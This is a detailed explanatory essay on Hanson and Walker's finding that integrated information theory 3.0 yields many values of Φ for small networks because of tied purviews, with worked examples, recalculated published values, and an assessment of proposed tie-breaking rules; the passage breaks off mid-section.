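# Hanson and Walker on the non-uniqueness of Φ in integrated information theory

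## How integrated information theory arrives at a single number

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that assigns every physical system a number, Φ ("big phi"), equal to the amount of consciousness in the system. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, found that the 2014 version of the theory, IIT 3.0, gives many values of Φ for nearly every small system they checked. For some systems, the values include both zero and positive numbers, so the theory doesn't determine whether the system is conscious at all.

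The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced IIT in 2004, building on the idea, which he had published with Gerald Edelman in 1998, that any conscious experience is a single whole and also one of an enormous number of possible experiences. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, credit the theory with inspiring the perturbational complexity index, a score for how varied the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. The score drops in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and clinicians have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. The index is only a stand-in for Φ. Nobody has calculated Φ for a brain, or for any other real physical system in full detail, and the exact values in the literature come from simplified models with a few parts.

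### From experience to mathematics

IIT starts with experience, whereas most research on consciousness starts with the brain and looks for the activity that accompanies experience. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) set out IIT 3.0 in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. They begin with five axioms, statements about experience that they take to be self-evident. Experience exists. It has structure, so one scene can hold a red triangle on the left and a blue square on the right. It is informative, since each experience is defined by how it differs from other possible ones. Even pure darkness is specific, because it differs from every frame of every film. Experience is also integrated, so seeing the word SONO in the middle of a page is more than seeing SO on one half-page and NO on another. Finally, it is exclusive, which means that at any moment there is one experience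 with definite borders rather than a blur of several partial ones.

Oizumi and colleagues then pair each axiom with a postulate about matter. The postulates are assumptions and are not claimed to be self-evident. A system consists of mechanisms in some state, and simple mechanisms combine into larger ones. To contribute to consciousness, a mechanism must make a difference to which past and future states are possible for its own system (information), in a way that its parts could not separately (integration). The last stage turns these requirements into formulas.

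The exclusion postulate matters most here. Oizumi and colleagues apply it at two levels. A mechanism can have only one cause and one effect, the most irreducible ones, and among overlapping sets of elements "only one set can be conscious". They argue for the first claim using a neuron with a few strong synapses and many weak ones. The cause of its firing could be the strong synapses, the strong ones plus some of the weak, all of them, or all of them plus stray receptors and cosmic rays hitting the membrane. To stop this list from growing forever, they use a causal version of Occam's razor, "causes should not be multiplied beyond necessity". They derive two requirements from it: there must be only one cause, and it must be the one whose loss would make the most difference.

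Moon (2019) pointed out in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* that a unique cause must be the most irreducible one, but the most irreducible cause is not guaranteed to be unique.

Oizumi and colleagues assert that an experience is identical to a certain mathematical structure, which the system's mechanisms specify. The shape of the structure is the content of the experience, or what it is like, and Φ is its quantity. A little ambiguity in the result would be tolerable in many theories, where a measurement is separate from the thing measured, as a thermometer's reading is separate from the temperature. In IIT, if the formula returns two structures for one system at one moment, either the system has two experiences at once, which contradicts the exclusion axiom, or it has one and the theory doesn't determine which.

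### The calculation in order

IIT 3.0 works on networks of simple elements that change state in discrete time steps. Its only input is a table of the probabilities that the network will move from each state to each other state. Oizumi and colleagues illustrate it with three logic gates. Gate A is an OR gate, which turns on if B or C was on in the previous step. Gate B is an AND gate, which turns on if A and C were both on. Gate C is an XOR gate, which turns on if exactly one of A and B was on. Currently, A is on and the other two are off.

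1. Choose a subsystem, meaning some set of elements, and hold everything outside it at its actual state. Here the subsystem is all three gates.

2. Cut it. A cut replaces the connections running from one part of the subsystem to the rest with random noise, in one direction only. The one-way rule has a reason, which Oizumi and colleagues explain with a company board. An employee who types up the minutes but never speaks to the board is affected by it without belonging to it. A part that only receives, or only sends, should likewise not count as integrated. Three elements allow six such cuts. The next five steps apply to the intact subsystem and then again to every cut version.

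3. Take each mechanism. A mechanism is any subset of the elements in its current state, so there are seven: the three single gates, the three pairs and the whole trio.

4. Compare purviews. A purview is a subset of elements one step earlier or one step later, and the question is how far the mechanism's present state narrows down what that subset was doing or will do. The answer is a probability distribution, the repertoire. Gate A is on, so B and C cannot both have been off. Over the past purview BC, the repertoire therefore gives probability 0 to "both off" and 1/3 to each of the other three combinations. Without any knowledge of A, all four would have had 1/4.

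5. Find φ (small phi) for each purview. Split the mechanism and purview into independent parts, recalculate the repertoire, and measure how far it has moved. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the number of elements whose state has to flip. Suppose the split lets A constrain B but leaves C to chance. "Both off" now has probability 1/6 and "only C on" has 1/6, while the remaining two keep their 1/3. Shifting 1/6 from "both off" to "only C on" restores the original, and since only one gate flips, the work is 1/6. Of all possible splits, the one that makes the least difference sets φ. This is a minimum. For gate A and the purview BC, no split does less damage than this one, so φ is 1/6.

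6. Pick the core cause and the core effect. The core cause is the past purview with the greatest φ, a maximum, and the core effect is the future purview with the greatest φ, another maximum. For gate A no past purview scores higher than 1/6, and the best future purview, gate B by itself, scores 1/4. The mechanism as a whole then gets the smaller of its two scores, a minimum, which is again 1/6. Oizumi and colleagues take the smaller because a mechanism is a bottleneck: what it registers about the past matters to the system only as far as it also affects the system's future.

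7. Assemble the cause-effect structure. This is the list of all mechanisms with φ above zero, each with its φ and with the repertoires of its core cause and core effect. In the example six of the seven mechanisms make the list. The pair AC has φ of zero and drops out. Oizumi and colleagues picture the result as a constellation, in which every mechanism is a star, its repertoires fix its position and its φ fixes its size.

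8. Measure Φ, the distance between the structure of the intact subsystem and the structure of the cut one. It is an earth mover's distance again, except that the "earth" is now φ and the distance it travels is the distance between repertoires. A mechanism that the cut destroys sends all its φ to a null point, where nothing constrains anything. Of all the cuts, the one that makes the least difference gives the final figure, Φ^MIP (the letters stand for "minimum information partition"). This too is a minimum. In the example the weakest cut is the one that puts noise on the connections from A and B to C. Gates A and B come through unchanged as mechanisms, the other four mechanisms vanish, and the published Φ is about 1.92.

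9. Repeat everything for every other subsystem. A set with a higher Φ than any set overlapping it is a complex, and only complexes are conscious. Its value is Φ^Max, a maximum.

The procedure takes a minimum or a maximum six times if the searches for a cause and for an effect are counted separately, which matches Hanson and Walker's count. Strictly, the amount of consciousness in the theory is Φ^Max, but researchers usually choose one subsystem, stop at Φ^MIP, and write it as plain Φ, partly to save computation. Hanson and Walker estimate that the full search over subsystems takes roughly 13^m elementary distance calculations for a network of m elements, or some 140 billion for ten. The shortcut doesn't affect their argument, because the problem they identify arises well before the last two steps.

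The non-uniqueness enters when the calculation picks a core cause or a core effect by taking the maximum φ over purviews. This step passes on the chosen purview's repertoire as well as its φ. Two purviews can tie for the highest φ and still have different repertoires, and since Φ depends on the repertoires, the choice between them can change Φ. Ties between splits in step 5 don't cause this problem, because that step passes on only the minimum value.

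In several places in their main text, Hanson and Walker write that the calculation selects the purview with the "smallest" or "minimum" φ. The correct choice is the purview with the greatest φ, which is how both their own appendix and Oizumi and colleagues define the core cause. The slip is easy to make because the calculation takes a minimum over splits immediately before it takes the maximum over purviews.

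### The paper and its neighbours

Hanson came to IIT from the search for life on other planets. *Falsification of the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (Hanson, 2021), his doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University under Walker's supervision, explains that he planned to find a measure of information processing that separates living from lifeless systems, with Φ as the leading candidate. He ended up criticizing Φ instead. The non-uniqueness argument, which already existed as a manuscript dated July 2020, became the dissertation's second chapter. Hanson and Walker (2021) posted a preprint under the same title on bioRxiv that April, and *Neuroscience of Consciousness* published the final version on 24 June 2023. The abstract of the dissertation chapter ends with the charge that the handling of IIT's core ideas "has been unscientific to date", but the journal abstract makes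 no such charge. Four months after the journal article, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) published the successor theory, IIT 4.0, in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

Hanson and Walker trace the basic observation to 2012, when Tononi acknowledged that Φ might be indeterminate for some systems. But nobody had checked how many published values this indeterminacy affected.

Critics have attacked nearly every step of IIT, including the axioms and the inference from axioms to postulates, and two of their objections are easy to confuse with Hanson and Walker's. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue that the postulates do not single out one formula, since other distance measures would fit them as well. They also argue that Φ has no definite value for physical systems in general, because the formula assumes a finite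 set of states and dynamics without memory. Brains as usually modelled fail the second condition, and Barrett and colleagues raise the same objection against IIT 4.0. The objection is serious, and arguably more damaging than Hanson and Walker's for anyone who hopes to apply the theory to a brain. But it mostly doesn't apply to the toy networks, which have finitely many states and no memory. IIT 3.0 also prescribes a distance measure for them, so one might have expected Φ to be well-defined in their case.

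The other complaint concerns testing. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) took a network with Φ above zero and built a counterpart in which signals flow only one way, so its Φ is zero. The counterpart has the same number of states and passes through them in the same pattern; only the binary labels on the states differ. If one system is conscious and the other is not, it is hard to see what observation of their behaviour could reveal the difference. Here Hanson and Walker take the value of Φ for each system as given and question whether anyone could confirm it.

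In their 2023 paper, Hanson and Walker accept the axioms, postulates and formula as Oizumi and colleagues wrote them. They apply the formula exactly as written to networks small enough to work through completely, and find that it gives several values of Φ for the same network.

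## How tied causes and effects give one system many values of Φ

The first detailed example of a tie came from the three-gate network that Oizumi and colleagues use to explain the theory. Krohn and Ostwald (2016), in *Computing Integrated Information*, recalculated that network and got the same φ values. But for the OR gate, they found three past purviews tied for the top score of 1/6: B alone, C alone, and BC. Oizumi and colleagues had reported only BC. The choice matters because the three repertoires differ in how much they narrow down the past. The repertoires for B and C are each 1/6 away from a distribution in which every past state is equally likely, while the repertoire for BC is 1/3 away.

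Tononi acknowledged the problem in a 2012 footnote, which Moon reproduces in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*. Tononi wrote that when tied repertoires cover equally many elements, only one of them is realized at any given time, "although which one is indeterminate".

### An AND gate and an OR gate

Hanson and Walker work through a smaller network of two gates, an AND gate A and an OR gate B. A is on if both gates were on one step earlier, and B is on if at least one was. Both gates are currently off.

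When gate A is the mechanism, its being off excludes only one past state, the one with both gates on. With A's digit first, the four possible states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Over the past purview AB, the repertoire assigns 1/3 to each of the first three states and 0 to 11. Over the past purview A, the repertoire covers only gate A's past state. A was off in two of the three remaining states, so off gets 2/3 and on gets 1/3. To compare this with the larger purview, the calculation assumes gate B was equally likely to be off or on, which splits 2/3 into 1/3 and 1/3, and 1/3 into 1/6 and 1/6. Purview B works the same way with the gates swapped.

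| Past purview of gate A | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| AB | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

The φ values come from splitting each mechanism from its purview. For purview A there is only one split. It changes the probabilities from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 and 1/2 by moving 1/6 of the probability by one flip, a distance of 1/6. For purview AB there are three splits. One lets A's present state constrain A's past but leaves B's past to chance, and it moves 1/6 from 10 to 11. Another does the reverse and moves 1/6 from 01 to 11. The third cuts off both at once and gives a distance of 1/3. The minimum is therefore 1/6, the same as for the two smaller purviews.

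The future purviews tie as well. Because A is off now, A will certainly be off at the next step. If A's present state were unknown, it would be off with probability 3/4. The difference gives a φ of 1/4, and purviews B and AB also score 1/4. (The appendix of Hanson and Walker prints A's effect distribution as [0, 1], which would mean that A is certain to turn on. The lines that follow need [1, 0], and the later arithmetic is correct.)

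Gate A therefore has three candidates for its core cause and three for its core effect. They combine in nine ways, and the mechanism's φ is 1/6 in all nine.

### Why only some ties matter

The tie between two splits of purview AB is harmless because both give 1/6, the value the calculation keeps. Krohn and Ostwald also found several equally good splits for the three-gate network, and these ties did not affect φ. They point out that a mechanism whose best φ is zero always has tied purviews, since every purview then has a φ of zero. These ties are also harmless, because such a mechanism is excluded from the cause-effect structure.

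When purviews tie with φ above zero, the choice between them can change Φ because their repertoires differ. Hanson and Walker illustrate this by measuring how far gate A's entry lies from the null point.

At the null point, each past state has probability 1/4. The future states are not equally likely, because Oizumi and colleagues define the unconstrained future by feeding random inputs to every gate. An AND gate then turns on a quarter of the time and an OR gate three quarters of the time. The future states 00, 01, 10 and 11 therefore have probabilities 3/16, 9/16, 1/16 and 3/16.

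Suppose we choose AB as both core cause and core effect. The cause repertoire [1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0] has an excess of 1/12 in each of three states, all of which has to go to 11. That takes one flip from 01, one from 10 and two from 00, so the distance is 4/12, or 1/3. The effect repertoire is [1/2, 1/2, 0, 0], at a distance of 1/2. The "earth" to be moved is the mechanism's φ of 1/6, so the total is

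(1/3 + 1/2) × 1/6 = 5/36, or about 0.139.

Now choose A as both core cause and core effect. The cause repertoire is [1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6], at a distance of 1/6, and the effect repertoire is [1/4, 3/4, 0, 0], at a distance of 1/4. The total is

(1/6 + 1/4) × 1/6 = 5/72, or about 0.069.

The second result is half the first, although the gate, its state and its φ are the same. Hanson and Walker write Φ for both numbers, but neither is the final Φ of the system. Each measures one mechanism's distance from the null point, whereas the system's Φ is calculated by comparing the whole structure before and after a cut.

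Krohn and Ostwald think the underlying mistake is that IIT 3.0 makes the amount of consciousness depend on its content. They think Φ should measure how much a system integrates, regardless of what it integrates. A defender of IIT 3.0 could reply that a cut that changes the repertoires changes the experience even if it preserves every φ, so Φ should reflect the change. Even if that reply is right, it requires definite repertoires, and a tie leaves them undetermined.

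### Following every branch

Most published values of Φ come from the standard software, PyPhi (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018). It returns one core cause and one core effect for each mechanism, and one Φ for each system. When purviews tie, it picks the largest, and if several are equally large, it picks the first one it found.

Hanson and Walker built PyPhi-Spectrum on top of PyPhi's own functions. When several options tie for a minimum or maximum, the program continues the calculation with each of them. It first lists every tied core cause and core effect for each mechanism, then assembles every cause-effect structure that these options allow. It does the same for each cut version of the system. It then measures the distance from every structure of the intact system to every structure of the cut versions and records each new value of Φ.

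As Mayner and colleagues explain, PyPhi makes each cut by averaging the receiving gate's behaviour over the possible states of the sending gate.

Gate B has the same three-way ties as gate A, with a φ of 1/2 for its causes and 1/4 for its effects. The pair AB doesn't count as a mechanism because if B is off, both gates must have been off one step earlier, so A's state adds nothing and φ is zero. With nine options for each gate, the intact system has 81 possible structures. Each of the two cuts removes some of the ties and leaves nine structures to compare with the intact system's 81, which makes 729 comparisons per cut.

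The program then has to find the possible values of Φ^MIP, the smallest Φ over all cuts, when each cut can have several values of Φ. In Hanson and Walker's example, one cut can have a value of 0, 1 or 2, and another can have a value of 1, 2 or 3. The smaller of the two can be 0, 1 or 2, depending on which values are paired. It can't be 3, because the first cut's value is never above 2. In general, Φ^MIP can't exceed the lowest maximum among the cuts.

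For the AND and OR gates, PyPhi-Spectrum finds 83 possible values of Φ^MIP, including zero. PyPhi returns only 0.0903.

### Where the zero comes from

The network is small enough that we can check by hand how it can have both a zero and a positive Φ. Cutting the connection from A to B can change only A's core effect and B's core cause, and cutting the connection from B to A can change only B's core effect and A's core cause. For each core cause and effect, the table shows how much the cut adds to Φ, depending on which of the tied purviews we chose for the intact system. Where a tie survives the cut, we assume that the same purview is chosen again.

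| Connection cut | What changes | Chose the gate itself | Chose both gates | Chose the other gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Core effect of A | 0 | 1/24 | 1/12 |
| A to B | Core cause of B | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| B to A | Core cause of A | 0 | 1/36 | 1/18 |
| B to A | Core effect of B | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

PyPhi breaks ties by taking the largest purview, which is both gates every time. Cutting the connection from A to B then gives 1/24 + 1/8 = 1/6. Cutting the one from B to A gives 1/36 + 1/16 = 13/144, or about 0.0903, and PyPhi returns this value because it is the smaller of the two.

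The core cause of A in the third row shows how these amounts are calculated. Before the cut, it is AB, with the repertoire [1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0]. After the cut, A's state carries no information about B's earlier state, so the core cause shrinks to A and the repertoire becomes [1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6]. This change moves 1/6 of the probability, and multiplying that by the mechanism's φ of 1/6 gives 1/36.

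Now suppose we choose each gate as its own core cause and its own core effect. These purviews have the same φ as the ones PyPhi selected, so IIT 3.0 gives no reason to reject them. But they depend only on each gate's connection to itself, so cutting either connection between the two gates leaves every φ and every repertoire the same. The distance is zero for both cuts, so Φ is zero and, according to the theory, the system isn't conscious.

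### Breaking the same tie twice

The pseudocode for PyPhi-Spectrum pairs every intact structure with every cut structure, so it can break the same tie one way before a cut and another way after it. For example, cutting the connection from A to B doesn't change gate A's inputs, so A's possible core causes are still A, B and AB. But the program includes cases where A's core cause is AB before the cut and B afterwards. Some of the resulting Φ then comes from switching between tied options, not from the cut.

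When the program combines the two cuts, it also pairs any value from one list with any value from the other, even if the two values started from different choices for the intact system.

Hanson and Walker can reply that they are applying the definition as written, and nothing in IIT 3.0 links the choice made before a cut to the choice made after it. Still, requiring the two choices to match would be a natural addition. They try four rules for handling ties, but they don't report what happens if one allows any choice as long as it stays the same throughout.

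The table above is enough to calculate which values of Φ^MIP this network can have when ties are broken consistently. There are 81 ways of fixing the choices for the intact system. For each one, we add the two amounts for each cut, and the smaller sum is Φ^MIP. This gives 12 different values, from zero to 13/72, or about 0.18. Most of the 83 values therefore depend on breaking ties inconsistently, and a careful user of the theory would have fewer to choose from.

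The conflict between zero and a positive value remains, because both calculations in the previous section kept their choices fixed. This conflict is a more serious problem for IIT than the number of possible values. Some vagueness about how conscious a system is might be acceptable in a theory, but here the same definition, applied consistently, makes the system conscious under one choice and unconscious under another.

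### Ties between overlapping systems

All of these ties occur within a single system, at the stage of the calculation that identifies each mechanism's causes and effects. A tie can also occur at IIT's last step, which selects the complex from overlapping sets of elements. Krohn and Ostwald give an example of this step without a tie. When all three gates of the earlier network are off, their modified formula for Φ gives 0.583 for the whole network and 1 for the pair AC, so AC is the complex. If two overlapping sets had shared the highest value, the formula would not have determined which elements belong to the conscious system.

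Hanson and Walker don't rely on ties of that sort, which can't occur in their two-gate example. A single gate can't be divided, so the pair is the only candidate for a complex, and its Φ^MIP is also Φ^Max.

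## What recalculating published values showed, and how proposed tie-breaking rules fared

To find out whether ties affect Φ values that researchers had relied on, and not just those of the AND and OR gates, Hanson and Walker ran PyPhi-Spectrum on ten small systems. They drew these from the dozen or so publications they knew of that report Φ values, keeping the systems they had enough computing power to analyze. Size was only a rough guide to how much computation a system needed, since one three-element system has thousands of possible cause-effect structures and another has just a few.

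| System | Elements | Φ from PyPhi | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photodiode (two gates copying each other) | 2 | 1.0000 | one |
| AND and OR gates | 2 | 0.0903 | several, including zero |
| OR, AND and XOR gates | 3 | 1.9167 | several, all positive |
| Fission yeast cell cycle | 3 | 0.0903 | several, including zero |
| Virus in a host cell, reduced model | 3 | 0.4375 | several, all positive |
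| Digital counter | 3 | 1.7187 | several, all positive |
| Four noisy AND gates | 4 | 0.1139 | several, including zero |
| MAJORITY, OR and two AND gates | 4 | 0.6597 | several, all positive |
| p53-Mdm2 regulatory network | 4 | 0.2153 | several, all positive |
| Virus in a host cell, full model | 5 | 0.3125 | several, all positive |

Two of these figures had not appeared in print. Other researchers had studied the AND and OR gates without giving a value, so Hanson and Walker used PyPhi's output. They also recalculated the p53 figure because the original study had used different settings.

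Only the photodiode has a single Φ value. Its gate A copies gate B's previous state, so A's state carries information only about B. Adding A to the purview contributes no information, so the larger purview has a φ of zero and doesn't tie with B. Hanson and Walker's abstract describes all the published values they considered as arbitrary selections from many alternatives, but the photodiode's value is an exception.

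For six of the other nine systems, ties change the value of Φ but never reduce it to zero. The remaining three are more serious because their possible values include both zero and positive numbers. Many of the 83 values for the AND and OR gates depend on breaking the same tie differently before and after a cut, and the other long lists probably contain such values too. The zeros don't depend on this inconsistency. The distance between two cause-effect structures is zero only if every φ and every repertoire is the same in both, so switching between tied purviews can't produce a zero. PyPhi's positive values also come from one rule applied throughout. Inconsistent tie-breaking therefore doesn't explain the conflict between zero and positive values in any of the three systems.

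The evidence on how widely the values spread is weaker. Hanson and Walker write that a system's possible Φ values often cover a range comparable to the full range possible for systems of that size. They support this with two-gate networks, where a typical range is about half a bit. In all 256 networks of two on-off gates, across every starting state, they found no Φ^MIP above 1.5, so half a bit is a third of the full range. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a quantity that is supposed to be exact.

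### The fission yeast cell cycle

One of the three serious cases had supported a biological conclusion. In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017), Marshall, Kim and colleagues used IIT 3.0 to look for self-regulating parts in a model of how a yeast cell divides. Walker, Tononi and Albantakis were co-authors. The model has nine proteins, each either present or absent, and a protein's next state depends on the balance between the proteins that activate it and those that inhibit it. Of the 512 possible starting states, 378 lead to the same final state, which corresponds to a completed division.

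Marshall and colleagues calculated Φ for every possible subsystem in that final state. They left out one protein, SK, which sends signals but never receives any. The other eight together had the highest Φ, at 0.431. A set of six had 0.001, and a set of three (Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1) had 0.090. Both smaller sets were local maxima of Φ, which they treat as a sign of a causal border. They suggested that the set of three is important to the network's self-regulation.

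For those three proteins, Hanson and Walker found 244 possible values of Φ, from 0.00 to 0.83. They couldn't check the larger sets, which were too big, but they expect similar results. If Φ is zero, the three proteins don't form an integrated system. Hanson and Walker conclude that the claim of biological importance is "entirely dependent on the arbitrary selection" of one value.

That conclusion is too strong, because Marshall and colleagues had other evidence for the same three proteins. They fixed one protein at a time in its final state and counted how many starting states then led to the usual ending. Fixing Cdc2/13, Ste9 or Rum1 increased the number. Fixing SK made no difference, and fixing any other protein reduced it. This test doesn't use Φ, so ties can't affect it. The ties do cast doubt on the narrower claim that the three proteins form an integrated system of their own.

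At the top of the range, tie-breaking could also move the border of the system. The published Φ is 0.431 for the eight proteins and 0.090 for the overlapping set of three, so the three can't be a complex. If 0.83 is a legitimate value for the three and the eight keep theirs, the three have the higher Φ and rule out the eight. But 0.83 may require breaking a tie inconsistently, and Hanson and Walker don't report which values remain when ties are broken consistently.

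### Rules for choosing between tied purviews

PyPhi avoids this problem by choosing the largest of the tied purviews. Tononi proposed this rule in a 2012 footnote, where he left ties between equally large purviews indeterminate. Oizumi and colleagues repeated it in a supplementary figure of the IIT 3.0 paper, because when two purviews have the same φ, the larger one gives information about more of the system. For the OR gate in their three-gate network, the rule selects BC over B or C alone.

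Krohn and Ostwald argue for the opposite rule, choosing the smallest purview, because by IIT's own version of Occam's razor BC is two causes where one would do. In their example, this eliminates BC but leaves B and C tied at 0.1667. To break this tie, they suggest looking at the mechanisms whose core causes are unique and picking the element that contributes to more of them, which is B. They admit that this second test won't always settle a tie.

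When Hanson and Walker applied the smallest-purview rule to their ten systems, it did little to reduce the number of Φ values. For the AND and OR gates, for example, the rule discards the purview containing both gates but leaves the two single-gate purviews tied. This removes the middle option from the earlier table of what each cut adds to Φ and keeps the two extremes. If we break the remaining ties consistently, Φ^MIP can still be 0, 1/18, 1/12, 1/8 or 13/72, but it can no longer be PyPhi's value of 13/144.

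Krohn and Ostwald also proposed a new definition of Φ that makes the choice of purview irrelevant to the amount. They add up the φ of every mechanism in the intact system, then subtract the total that remains after the least damaging cut:

Φ = Σφ (intact) − Σφ (cut).

For the three-gate network, the total φ drops from 1.667 to 0.333, so Φ is 1.333 instead of 1.92. The total is a sum over mechanisms, and each mechanism counts once however many of its purviews are tied, although Hanson and Walker describe it as adding up the tied values. Tied purviews have the same φ by definition, so the result is always unique.

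Krohn and Ostwald's new definition gives Φ = 0 for the AND and OR gates. Their φ values stay at 1/6 and 1/4 after either cut, so the total is 5/12 before and after. Hanson and Walker count this against the definition because the two gates are clearly connected and a cut changes what each one does with its inputs. Krohn and Ostwald could answer that connected gates are not necessarily integrated, and that IIT 3.0 as written also allows a zero here.

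Two other difficulties are harder to answer. As Krohn and Ostwald acknowledge, a cut can occasionally create mechanisms that the intact system lacked. These "magic cuts", as the PyPhi documentation calls them, could make the new Φ negative. Krohn and Ostwald respond that such a cut changes the system profoundly and shouldn't count as the least damaging one, but they leave the details to future work. The definition also leaves the core causes tied, so it settles how conscious a system is but not the content of its experience.

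In *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, Moon proposes rejecting every tied purview. In IIT, to exist is to make a difference. Suppose a mechanism has two past purviews, AB and CD, each with a φ of 3. If we remove AB, CD still gives the mechanism a φ of 3, so AB makes no difference. The same argument applies to CD. Moon concludes that neither exists from the system's own point of view, and that the core cause is the purview with the highest φ that no other purview shares.

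Hanson and Walker call Moon's rule perhaps the most principled of the proposals, but it also gives zero for the AND and OR gates. All three past purviews of gate A are tied, so rejecting them leaves none to use. The same happens to the OR gate in the three-gate network, where B, C and BC are the only past purviews with φ above zero. Hanson and Walker's summary of the rule omits the step of moving down the list of purviews after rejecting tied ones, so some of the zeros they report for larger systems may not follow from Moon's full procedure.

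Moon also needs a further argument to get from "neither AB nor CD is necessary" to "neither exists". Removing AB or CD alone changes nothing, but removing both does. Moon recognizes that this resembles what philosophers call causal overdetermination. For example, if two people each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, the victim would have died even if only one of them had fired, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused the death.

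### Three majority gates

Of the four proposals, only the largest-purview rule gave a single positive value for all ten systems, which is the best reply to the charge that the published values are arbitrary. Oizumi and colleagues stated the rule and gave a reason for it when they introduced IIT 3.0, and PyPhi applied it automatically. A defender can say that most of the values PyPhi-Spectrum found come from choices the theory's authors had already rejected.

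This reply works for the ten systems if we accept the rule as part of the theory. It is less clear that we should, because none of the postulates requires the rule, and Krohn and Ostwald reach the opposite rule from the theory's own principle of parsimony. Hanson and Walker also argue that the rule succeeds only because of the systems sampled. Most of the ten consist of gates with two inputs, where the tied purviews are nearly always A, B and AB. AB is larger than the other two, so the rule selects it.

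Hanson and Walker's counterexample is a network of three majority gates. Each gate receives input from all three, including itself, and turns on if at least two were on one step earlier. All three are currently off. They find that this network has a range of Φ^MIP values even when they always choose the largest purview.

We can find the tie by hand. Take gates A and B together as the mechanism, and ask what their being off tells us about the past purview AB. The calculation treats gate C's past state as random noise. If A and B were both off, a majority gate was certain to be off at the next step. If one of them was on, the chance was 1/2, and if both were on, it was 0. Since two gates are off now and the calculation gives each of them independent noise, we square these numbers to get 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives the repertoire

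[2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0].

The least damaging split ignores one of the two gates in the mechanism. That leaves [1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0], which is 1/6 away from the unsplit distribution, so φ is 1/6. The purviews AC and BC also score 1/6 because all the gates follow the same rule. The full purview ABC scores zero because it leaves no input to replace with noise. One gate being off then already shows that at least two of the three gates were off before, and the second gate being off adds nothing. Single-gate purviews score 0.15. The pair AB therefore has three tied core causes, and the largest-purview rule can't choose between them because they are the same size.

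A rule based on the network alone cannot break some of these ties. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the network, its state and the mechanism AB unchanged, but it exchanges the purviews AC and BC, so a rule that prefers AC to BC must rely on the labels. A rule based on the network could still pick the purview AB, for example because it contains the same gates as the mechanism, but that choice would need a justification. In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues use a different criterion, which typically also favours larger purviews.

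### Whether ties persist in larger systems

Majority gates are a little closer to neurons than two-input gates are, but three of them are still far from a brain. Hanson and Walker argue that exact ties become more common as systems grow, even though there are more ways for two repertoires to differ. Their argument uses the pigeonhole principle. If there are more purviews than possible values of φ, some purviews must have the same value.

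For a system with n states, Hanson and Walker count n! purviews. They assume that probabilities come in units of 1/n and conclude that there are at most n² distributions. Since φ is a distance between two distributions, it can take at most n⁴ values. The ratio n!/n⁴ grows without limit, so they infer that ties get worse as n increases.

Both counts are wrong. A purview is a non-empty subset of the elements, and N elements have 2^N − 1 of those, as Krohn and Ostwald also say. If each element is either on or off, the system has n = 2^N states and therefore n − 1 purviews. Three elements have eight states and seven purviews, whereas 8! is 40,320. Hanson and Walker's ratio implies nearly ten purviews for every possible value of φ in this network, which has only seven in total. Their own appendix on computing time counts purviews as subsets.

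The number of distributions is also too low. There are C(2n − 1, n) ways to divide n equal units of probability among n states, which is 35 for four states, whereas n² is 16. Probabilities also don't always come in units of 1/n. The AND gate's repertoire over four states is [1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0], and 1/3 is not a multiple of 1/4.

With the corrected counts, a system with four states has three purviews and up to 35 × 35 = 1,225 pairs of distributions. Because the possible pairs far outnumber the purviews, and the gap widens as n grows, the pigeonhole principle doesn't force any ties. Even if the argument worked, it would prove only that some two purviews share a φ value, whereas only ties for the highest φ affect Φ.

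This doesn't show that ties become rare. Many different pairs of distributions are the same distance apart, and the AND gate's three past purviews all tie despite the 1,225 pairs. Those ties come from the gate's symmetry, and large systems can be symmetrical too. It is still unknown whether ties become more or less common as systems grow, and the ten systems can't show this because none has more than five elements.

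Moon suggests that noise might resolve ties in real systems, but it doesn't always. The network of four AND gates in Hanson and Walker's test is noisy and still has several values of Φ, including zero. Each gate turns on when both inputs are on, and about 30% of the time otherwise. Because the noise is the same for all four gates, it preserves the symmetry between them.

Uneven noise can break a tie, but the winner depends on the noise. In the earlier two-gate network, A is an AND gate whose past purviews A, B and AB tie at a φ of 1/6. If A turns on by mistake 1% of the time when A was on and B was off, purview A wins with a φ of about 0.169, against 0.166 for AB. If the same 1% error happens only when both gates were off, AB wins by the same margin. Neurons are never perfectly identical, so exact ties may well be rare in a brain. But where two purviews nearly tie, differences between neurons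 too small to measure could decide which one is the core cause.

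## What non-uniqueness means for the theory, and how IIT 4.0 deals with ties

Hanson and Walker argue that if there are ties, either every possible value of Φ is valid, so one system has several experiences at once, or IIT needs another postulate to choose between the values. The first option contradicts the exclusion axiom. The second, in their view, is more than a mathematical fix and points to a problem in the theory's "hard core", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for the claims that supporters of a research programme refuse to give up. Hanson and Walker also quote Moon's remark that the problem "shakes IIT to the ground". However, Moon wrote his paper to solve the problem, and he thought a solution would strengthen the theory.

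### From one experience to one cause

A tie concerns the causes of a single mechanism, so it contradicts the exclusion axiom only if having one experience requires each mechanism to have one cause. In *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, Moon admits that this requirement isn't obvious, because a mechanism might have several causes while the experience as a whole stayed definite, but he then argues that this can't happen.

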